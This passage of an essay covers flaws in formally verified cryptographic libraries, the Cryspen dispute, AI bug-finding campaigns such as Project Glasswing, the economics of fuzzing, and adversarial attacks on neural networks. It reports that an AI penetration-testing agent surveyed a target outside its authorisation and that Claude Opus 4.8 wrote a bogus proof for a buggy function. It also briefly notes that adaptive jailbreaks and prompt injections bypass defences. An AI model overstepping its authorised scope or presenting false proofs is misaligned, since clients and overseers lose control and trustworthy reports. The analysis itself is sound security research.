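In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. By his count, 11 of the 13 were new.

One of the nine had already left some Signal users with messages that their devices could not decrypt. Computers can store the bytes of a number in either order, and versions of the ML-KEM code for different processors used different orders. In October 2024, a developer on OpenBSD, the project that maintains OpenSSH, had found another byte-order fault in the code OpenSSH took from libcrux. OpenBSD's *upstream* (2024) corrects it.

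Another bug caused libcrux to produce wrong results on some ARM computers. Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two machines. One machine lacked a processor instruction that libcrux uses, and the unverified fallback code passed its inputs incorrectly. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures among the effects.

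The bug with the highest official severity rating was in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Like WPA2, it numbers its messages and must never use a number twice with the same key. It stored the count in 32 bits, so the count silently returned to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages. A check meant to prevent this never triggered, because its limit was too large for any 32-bit number to reach. An eavesdropper could then combine two messages as in the KRACK attack, and with one of the encryption options could also forge messages. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026) rates the bug 9.3, or critical. That seems high for most users, since a program sending a thousand messages a second would need about 50 days under a single key to trigger it.

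Hpke-rs also omitted a check on public keys that its standard requires. An attacker could supply a malformed key that made the shared secret all zeros, and anyone could then work out the encryption keys.

The ML-DSA code that verifies signatures contained a check that could never fail. A signature includes a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA the verifier must reject the signature if any number reaches 130,994 in size. Libcrux set this limit at 262,066 because a programmer had doubled one term. The signature format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so no signature could fail the check. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that a malicious signer could produce a signature that libcrux accepts and every correct program rejects. One computer could then accept a software update as genuine while another rejects it. The post doesn't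 show that somebody without the signing key could forge a signature.

Some of the other findings are minor. For example, an unnecessary step in generating keys for an older signature scheme cut the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the five types into which Kobeissi sorts the bugs. A processor instruction may behave differently from its model. The code that calls a verified routine may leave out a required check or mishandle an error. A specification may be consistent but omit a rule that real uses depend on. Programmers may make a mistake when they assemble verified pieces into a complete function. The specification or the proof may be wrong.

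He also found all five types in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. But Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of its libraries. It also reruns the proofs automatically whenever the code changes and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has proved for which processor. This comparison is the most useful part of the preprint for anyone choosing a library, because it separates the limits of every verified system from those that better management would remove.

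### A wrong constant in the specification

One of the four errors inside the verified part is simple enough to follow in full. ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses each number to *d* bits before sending it, and the receiver expands it again. For a compressed value *y*, the standard's answer is 3329*y*/2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. Computers usually divide whole numbers by discarding the remainder, which always rounds down. Adding half the divisor first fixes this:

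Decompress(*y*) = ⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

The brackets mean "round down". Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). The number 1664 is correct in the matching formula for compression, which divides by 3329, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* concludes that the author used it for both. (In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs, and Kobeissi's later texts use that name.)

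With *d* = 1, *y* can only be 0 or 1. The correct formula turns 0 into ⌊1/2⌋ = 0 and 1 into ⌊3330/2⌋ = 1665. The specification turned 0 into ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832 and 1 into ⌊4993/2⌋ = 2496.

ML-KEM uses this case to encode the bits of a secret message. The correct values, 0 and 1665, are about as far apart as possible because the numbers wrap round to 0 after 3328. Encryption adds small random errors, and the receiver reads each bit by checking whether the result is closer to 0 or 1665. The faulty specification gives 832 for a 0 and 2496 for a 1. These are the last numbers that the receiver would read as a 0 and a 1 respectively, so an error of +1 would flip either bit. Without added errors, both values would still decode correctly, so a simple test that compressed them again would have passed.

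The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. For *d* = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software is wrong to say that they disagree on every input for all five values. The error does not affect the finding, which anyone can confirm with the arithmetic above.

The Rust code that Cryspen shipped used the correct formula, so no user received a wrong answer because of this error. The error had been in the specification file since its first version in August 2024. That version also omitted a conversion step from its description of encryption, but the shipped code was correct there too.

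### How a build can pass with unchecked proofs

A developer using a proof assistant can admit a statement, which means telling the assistant to accept it without proof. This lets the developer see whether the rest of an argument works before filling in a difficult step. It also saves time when Z3 takes hours on part of a project that nobody has changed.

F* can admit a whole module at once. It still checks that the file is well formed, but it accepts without proof every statement it would otherwise have sent to Z3. The build then finishes without an error, as it would if Z3 had proved everything, so only someone who reads the build settings can tell the difference.

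According to Symbolic Software, the module that should have linked Cryspen's encryption code to the specification was on the list of admitted modules, which F* accepts without checking their proofs, while a status page in the same repository described it as verified for correctness. If F* had checked the link, it would have rejected it, because the code gives 0 for an input of 0 and the specification gave 832. Someone would then have investigated the failure and found the wrong constant.

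Symbolic Software argues that even a complete set of proofs would have shown only that the code was correct against the wrong definition. That can't be right, because the code did not match that definition, so trying to finish the proof would have been a good way to find the mistake. A finished proof leaves a specification error undetected when the code contains the same error or when the proved property does not depend on the faulty part.

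Another module contained a false statement that a routine for reading 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, produces only numbers that fit in one bit. A programmer had apparently copied it from the one-bit version, in a change meant to supply real proofs for statements that had been accepted without them. But the error survived for a similar reason. The build settings classed the module as slow and accepted it without proof by default, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned on full checking.

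The last of the four errors is in the ML-DSA specification, where a function that should multiply *x* by *y* multiplies *x* by itself. Proofs in F* rely on a list of unproved statements about this function, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, rather than on its definition. Symbolic Software says the error makes every proof built on those statements unsound. That conclusion seems too strong. The statements it cites are true of ordinary multiplication, so a proof that used only those would still work after someone corrected the definition. The larger problem is that nobody had proved the statements, since trying to do so would have exposed the error.

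### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, then Cryspen's chief research scientist and now its head, answered the first round of criticism on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan 2026), which draws on his experience with HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Another 1,800 lines of C, called stubs, connect this code to particular platforms and have no proof.

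In nine years of use, the team twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, such as errors in handling byte order on machines the team had not tested. The stubs are little more than 1% of the generated code, so this supports his claim that proof removed most of the bugs from the rest. This is his account of his own project, but it fits what outside researchers found in CompCert.

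Bhargavan accepts that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as unverified ones do. He admits he introduced the bug in the ARM replacement code and had tested only on newer machines, which never ran that code. He also says that not all of libcrux is verified, that the library is still in pre-release, and that the company has begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

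Bhargavan then wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and Symbolic Software responded by citing the two specification errors and the false statement about 12-bit numbers. His sentence is defensible if "verified code" means the Rust that runs on users' machines, since none of the three made it behave wrongly. But Cryspen had listed the modules concerned as verified, and a module whose proof nobody has checked is unverified, whether or not it contains a bug. Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must pass verification again before the team accepts any change to the repository. The build settings that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this and are more specific than his description.

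Bhargavan also acknowledges that a compiler can undo libcrux's protection against timing attacks, a weakness it shares with most cryptographic libraries. If a program uses an ordinary "if" to choose between two values according to a secret bit, the time it takes may reveal the bit. Careful programmers instead write constant-time code, which combines both values using arithmetic that runs the same instructions either way. A compiler can detect this pattern and turn it back into an "if" because that runs faster. A theorem like CompCert's would not rule this out, because the output is the same and the theorem ignores timing. Cryspen tries to prevent the problem through coding practices but proves nothing about timing in the compiled program, and Bhargavan asks anyone worried about such attacks to talk to the company first.

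One remedy is to prove the property after compilation. Another is to do without a compiler. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written by AI systems, consists entirely of assembly code, with proofs that it is correct and constant-time. The constant-time proofs still depend on a model of how long each instruction takes.

Apple's experience supports Bhargavan's view that proof and testing are both worth doing. When Apple verified its own ML-KEM and ML-DSA code, it found that an early version of ML-DSA was missing a step, which could have produced incorrect output in rare cases. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that conventional testing would probably have missed the error. Apple fixed it before release and still recommends combining proof with ordinary tests.

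### The critic's interests and the later fixes

Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute. His firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs, with benchmarks that favour hpke-ng. *Verification Theatre* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Kobeissi revised it repeatedly between February and June. His posts also contain a lot of invective. He says that Cryspen blocked his firm's account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive then merged the same fixes under his own name.

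The evidence for the bugs does not depend on trusting him. In its own security advisories, Cryspen credits him with first reporting several of them, including the repeated message numbers and the missing check on public keys. GCVE (2026) records that hpke-rs 0.6.0 uses a 64-bit counter and does not let it wrap round. On 4 March, Cryspen fixed the ML-DSA signature check and another fault in how the verifier reads signatures. Other people found bugs too. Valsorda reported the ARM failure, and the GCVE advisory for hpke-rs credits Scott Arciszewski with reporting two further issues.

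Kobeissi's firm has since published a test suite for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with each test targeting a known kind of bug. Version 0.0.8 of libcrux passed 54 of the ML-KEM tests and failed none, according to Symbolic Software (2026). A favourable result from a hostile tester is fairly good evidence that the ML-KEM code now works, but it does not show whether the proofs are complete.

### When the person writing the proof is not trusted

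All of these errors look like accidents. *Verification Facade*, a second preprint that Kobeissi published in April 2026, examines what a dishonest developer could do. It presents five examples of cryptographic code that compiles, passes functional tests and goes through hax without a warning, although the proof leaves a security gap. Kobeissi distinguishes this from "verification theatre", his term for claiming a proof that nobody has checked. In a "facade", the checker runs but establishes less than a reader would assume.

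*The Verification Facade*, by Symbolic Software, reports that F* fully accepted three of the five examples. The other two failed, which the firm attributes to an unrelated limitation of F*. Kobeissi calls all five "exploits", which makes some of them sound worse than they are. In two, the code is correct, and his point is that F* could not have distinguished it from an incorrect version, which ordinary tests would catch in both cases. He also confirms that hax provides real proofs for simple arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of steps, and he told its developers about one easily corrected fault before publishing.

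The more serious problem is that proof languages let developers state assumptions without proving them. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a single false assumption can make every later step succeed. An honest developer uses assumptions for facts that are tedious to prove, and a reviewer can reasonably check a sample of them. If the developer may be an adversary, the reviewer has to read every one. The reviewer also has to run the checker independently with nothing admitted, check that the specification describes the right property, and have some reason to believe that the translation into the proof language preserves the program's meaning.

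If the checker is trustworthy, we therefore don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof steps, but only if somebody else controls the specification and the assumptions. Those can still take a lot of reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written proofs about Signal's software that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules.

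## AI systems as bug finders and as proof writers

AI systems can now write proofs like the ones about Signal's software, and they can search code for flaws far faster than a human tester. Faster search helps attackers as well as defenders, so it doesn't necessarily make software safer. Whether it does depends largely on how the number of bugs found grows with the effort spent looking.

### The cost of the next bug

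Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this growth with two popular fuzzers and almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of extra machines by compressing the timings of recorded runs, which ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines. Doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. In a fixed time, however, each doubling added at most a roughly constant number of new bugs, so each further bug required exponentially more machine time. Böhme and Falk explain that random inputs trigger a few bugs often and most bugs extremely rarely, so each doubling reveals only a few more.

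Their model also shows what happens when both sides search at random. Suppose an input triggers a certain bug with probability *p*. The defender tries *N* inputs and repairs whatever turns up, and the attacker tries *M*. The chance that the defender misses the bug and the attacker finds it is

(1 − *p*)^*N* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*] = (1 − *p*)^*N* − (1 − *p*)^(*N* + *M*)

Let *S*(*n*) be the expected number of bugs that *n* inputs find. If the defender tries *N* inputs and the attacker tries *M*, adding up each bug's chance of being found by the attacker but missed by the defender gives *S*(*N* + *M*) − *S*(*N*), the expected number of such bugs. If each doubling of the inputs finds *c* more bugs, this number is *c* × log₂(1 + *M*/*N*).

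Only the ratio of *M* to *N* matters here, so neither side gains if AI multiplies both sides' searching by a hundred. An attacker with as many machines as the defender can expect to find *c* bugs that the defender missed. An attacker with a ten-thousandth as many, like Paddy in Ross Anderson's model, can expect to find almost none.

Anderson's assumptions lead to a different answer because he treated all one million bugs as equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk list that case as an exception to their law, along with a program that has only one bug left. The table below multiplies Paddy's 1,000 hours a year and Brian's 10 million by the same factor, and assumes that Brian repairs every bug he finds.

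| Factor for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian misses a given bug | Bugs left for Paddy to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

More efficient search helps Paddy at first, because he finds more bugs while Brian still misses many of them. Brian ends up better off than he started only when search becomes more than about 650 times as efficient, by which time he has found nearly every bug. Under Böhme and Falk's law, Brian never reaches that point while rarer bugs remain.

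One of their examples understates the danger. A company fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times its usual number, and finds five more critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines has at most a 15% chance of finding another. But five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, so the attacker should expect to find about 1.2 bugs under the formula above. The 15% equals log 2 / log 100, so they probably forgot to multiply by five.

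Both models count every hour of searching equally. In a comment that Böhme and Falk reprint, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann objected that a better tool can reduce the effort needed to find an individual bug by orders of magnitude. If so, years of fuzzing with the old tool give the defender little assurance against an attacker who has the new one. A defender who gets the new tool first, or who uses it on code before release, improves the ratio.

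### What AI bug finders have reported

Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

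Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg, costing about $10,000, found several vulnerabilities. One dated from a 2010 change to the code, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, so this supports Aschermann's point that a different kind of search can find bugs that more of the same search would miss.

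Anthropic then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). These are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone has checked them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real. They confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%.

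Anthropic also reports results from its partners. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

False reports are rarest where a machine can check the claim. Memory errors are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects them when the program runs. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, every one was real. For other kinds of flaw, a person has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong and whether an attacker could reach it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

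Stenberg's count comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger in September and found 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. He takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of findings were real. The counts don't justify that doubt, because the withdrawn findings are only 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger and maintainers had not yet settled most of the rest.

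His severity figures are more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The samples differ, but maintainers know best how people use their software, and their lower figure is closer to what Anthropic's reviewers found in May.

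Repairs have not kept up with discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities on 22 May, of which 97 had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled to 4,458. Anthropic says its count misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But by May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

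The formula for attackers and defenders assumes that defenders fix each bug as soon as they find it. When fixes take months, an attacker with a similar model can find and exploit bugs the defender already knows about. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit in the long run by fixing code before they ship it, but accept that attackers may benefit first.

Outsiders can check only a small part of this record. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic's reason is that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its secret reports. These will later let it prove that it had the reports in April, but they don't show how serious the flaws are.

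The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides independent evidence about break-ins rather than bug counts. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as an improvement over its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version, tested a month later, completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

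A client who hires an AI penetration tester needs to know whether it can break in, whether its written report is true, and whether it keeps to its authorised targets. According to *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026), researchers mostly score these agents on captured "flags", which are themselves proof of a break-in, and neglect the last two questions. When dos Santos tested his own tool, it began surveying a target outside its signed authorisation.

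None of these counts measures how many bugs remain. A method from ecology can estimate the total. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, with *m* in common, there are about *n*₁*n*₂/*m* bugs in all. For example, if each search finds 100 bugs and 10 of them are the same, the estimate is 1,000. Real searches tend to find the same easy bugs, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so Claude's findings overlap somewhat with other people's, but nobody has published enough data for a proper estimate.

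### A verified compression program under attack

In April 2026 a programmer used an AI bug finder to test a program that other AI systems had written and proved correct. The program, lean-zip, is a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents built it without human help in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of its main theorems, given in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing any data shorter than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression setting, and then decompressing the result returns the original.

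The programmer removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to a Claude agent without mentioning that it was verified, so that the agent wouldn't give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, on tasks from compressing data to unpacking whole archives. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 test files modelled on past zlib flaws. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it.

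Claude found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine the sum wraps round to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program then reads its data into a space that is far too small. This is the same kind of mistake as in the check `i + 4 <= ARRAY_LEN`, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

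The other flaw was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. Lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the archive, so a 156-byte archive containing a file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program checks the number first. Nobody had specified or proved anything about this part of lean-zip, although the post at first describes all the code under test as verified.

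Both flaws lay outside the proofs, as did most of the bugs in CompCert and the verified distributed systems. But the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for proof than it looks, because the archive reader had no theorems and no memory errors of its own either. Lean, like the Ivory language on the HACMS quadcopter, prevents most memory errors even without proofs, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its report on the code. An unverified compression program in Lean might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

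The theorem also covers less than it seems to. It concerns only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, whereas an attacker would send other data. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem too, though lean-zip's further proofs about the standard compression format rule out such a trivial program.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Proof has always cost far more labour than testing. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the work grows with the square of a program's length. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of *n* lines needs

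20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years

Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, and verifying Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million. Because the labour grows with the square of the program's length, an AI that made verifiers a hundred times faster would let them handle programs only ten times as long for the same labour.

This formula takes its effort figures from a single project and leaves out the work of writing specifications. It also overestimates the work for software that divides cleanly into parts, since two separate proofs of 10,000 lines each should take twice as much work as one, not four times as much. The essay lists zlib, which has 55,000 lines, among programs worth verifying, and the formula gives about 600 person-years for it. Lean-zip took far less work, but its agents wrote a new program in a language suited to proof, which is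 much easier than verifying the existing C code.

The essay's author expected AI to make verification three to ten times faster over the next few years. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, describes a speedup of about that size. One of its proofs took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. A year later its engineers estimated, without repeating the proof, that AI agents could do more than 95% of it, with less than a week of human work.

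Nobody has to trust these agents, because a proof checker can check their proofs. Checking a proof, like checking a finished sudoku, takes only the rules, however hard the solution was to find. The checker needs to implement only the rules of the logic, not a way to find proofs, so it can be small enough for people to inspect. This works only if the checker checks every step, which Cryspen's build settings did not always make it do.

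Bad bug reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers, because each one can take a person hours to dismiss. AI-written formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check them and reject the bad ones. Pen-and-paper proofs don't have this safeguard. When Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a pen-and-paper proof that one of its functions met its specification, the function contained a bug, but the model produced a bogus proof anyway.

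### The firm that says proof found more

That function was part of a trial in which Category Labs compared verification with review by AI. Monad accepts transactions based on account balances that are three blocks old, so the sender may have spent the money by the time a transaction runs. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account so that the sender can still pay the fee. The engineers set out to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

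An early design checked only the sender's balance after each transaction. But a transaction can also run a program that empties someone else's account, and that person might then be unable to pay for their next transaction. The engineers found this gap in 2025 while writing the proof. Opus 4.8 missed it in June 2026 when they gave it the same design document, though it found another bug that was perhaps more subtle. It also missed a C++ memory error that a proof had exposed, even though the engineers had told it what kind of error to look for.

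For the function with the bogus proof, the engineers had proved the design correct, but a programmer then implemented it with a mistake in the code that crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the mistake. When the engineers gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for an input that would violate the specification, it found the bug without having to complete a proof.

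This is useful evidence that a precise specification helps an AI search, but it doesn't establish that proof finds more bugs than AI review. Category Labs mostly chose bugs that its proofs had already found, which favored proof in the comparison. The crash had revealed the mistake in the function before anyone tried to verify it, and the firm claims only that a proof would have caught it. Claude also found a bug in a function that nobody had proved correct. Category Labs, which is recruiting verification engineers, admits that its sample is too small for firm conclusions.

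The gap between review and proof may also be closing. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed another design bug when reviewing but found it when attempting a proof. In June, Opus 4.8 found the same bug by review alone, though Category Labs can't rule out that the earlier discussion of it was in the newer model's training data.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem expresses what people want. An AI could prove every statement it was given and still leave a system insecure if someone had left a requirement out of the specification. *A Strange Attractor* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including one of Amazon's encryption libraries. AI can help draft a specification, but somebody still has to know what the software should do.

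Asking an AI for counterexamples before asking for a proof can save days of work. Category Labs found that agents sometimes spent days trying to prove a false statement, then found a counterexample at once when asked for one. Its engineers now write the specification, ask for counterexamples, correct the design, and attempt a proof only when the model finds no more. This catches designs that violate the specification, but it doesn't reveal requirements missing from the specification.

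A system that refused every transaction would satisfy Monad's fee guarantee, and an internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. In other cases, someone whose account took part in another person's transaction could make the whole transaction fail by spending too much of their own reserve. The proof allowed both problems. After they were found, Category Labs described properties that would have excluded them.

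## What has been proved about neural networks, and attacks outside the proofs

A neural network that names the animal in a photograph computes its answer from millions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on labelled examples. Engineers can specify what a compression library should do, even if they leave something out, but nobody can state precisely which arrangements of pixels show a panda. With no specification to prove the network correct against, researchers have proved narrower properties instead. Much of this work tries to show that no small change to a given picture will change the network's answer, a property that attackers had found very easy to violate.

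### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and mislabels the altered copy, though the two look identical to the human eye. In an early report, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such alterations by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error. The same alteration could fool a second network trained on different pictures.

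Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable to these examples mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a network multiplied each colour value in a picture by a weight and added up the results. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel. Suppose also that every weight has size *w*, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount *ε*. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest, every change raises the total, which grows by 150,528*εw*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by √150,528 × *εw*, or about 388*εw*.

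The attacker therefore does about 388 times better than chance, and a tester who added random noise to pictures would conclude that the network was very stable. Similarly, a million random tests of the check `i + 4 <= ARRAY_LEN` would probably have missed the four bad inputs.

An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute its gradient, which shows how much the error would grow if each colour value rose slightly. The attacker changes the picture a little in the direction that increases the error most, then computes the gradient again and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. After each step, the attacker brings the picture back to within a small permitted distance of the original.

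### Defences that relied on testing

Many researchers proposed defences and tested them against attacks of this kind. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that came without proofs, all from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence resisted an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They removed the gradient, randomised it or made it useless, so the standard attack failed even though adversarial examples still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

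One kind of defence, for example, cleaned each picture with a filter before the network saw it, and the filter was built so that nobody could compute a gradient through it. Because such a filter must leave the picture looking much the same, Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through it as usual and then computed the gradient as if the filter had done nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Where a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

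The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Under attack, the better of the two still correctly labelled 47% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its inventors' claims. So a defence without a proof can withstand attack, at least partially.

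Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence survived a test only because the attack was poor. For example, an attacker allowed to change a picture without limit should always succeed, since they could replace the panda with a cat. If the attack sometimes fails even then, the attack is poor and the test doesn't show whether the defence works.

Researchers followed this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then picked 13 recent defences from the leading conferences, bypassed all of them, and found that most added no robustness.

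Almost all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but often they had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues worked much more like Bishop's penetration testers. They read each paper and its code, wrote down reasons the defence might fail, and built an attack around the most promising reasons. One defence kept only the largest few values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, which made the output jump about so much that the gradient was useless. An attacker can then do without the gradient by trying slightly different pictures and comparing the network's scores. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried.

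Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the inventors of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked (the inventors of the other did not reply to the first message). The Air Force's tiger teams had never been known to fail either. Tramèr's result also suggests that people are badly placed to test their own defences, because they will probably overlook the same attacks in testing that they overlooked in design.

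Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections hide instructions in text that the model reads.

### Certificates and exact verifiers

A certificate is a proof that no change to one particular input, up to a stated size, alters a neural network's output. Unlike a test that found no failures, it covers all adaptive attacks that stay within that size, including ones nobody has invented yet.

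The size of a change is usually the straight-line distance between the two pictures. With every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

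Exact verifiers determine whether any change to a picture, up to a given size, alters a network's answer. This is difficult because many networks are built from units that pass a value on if it is positive and otherwise give zero. With 100 such units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of these two behaviours, and the verifier has to rule out a wrong answer in all of them. Verifiers can discard most combinations in bulk, but Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had been shown to work beyond about 100,000 activations (the values that the units compute). Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that made them less capable.

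Conservative verifiers are faster because they can stop without an answer when they fail to prove that no harmful change exists, which sometimes happens even when the network is safe. In 2019, no conservative method that worked on ordinary networks could handle networks good enough for ImageNet, a standard test in which the network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

### Randomised smoothing

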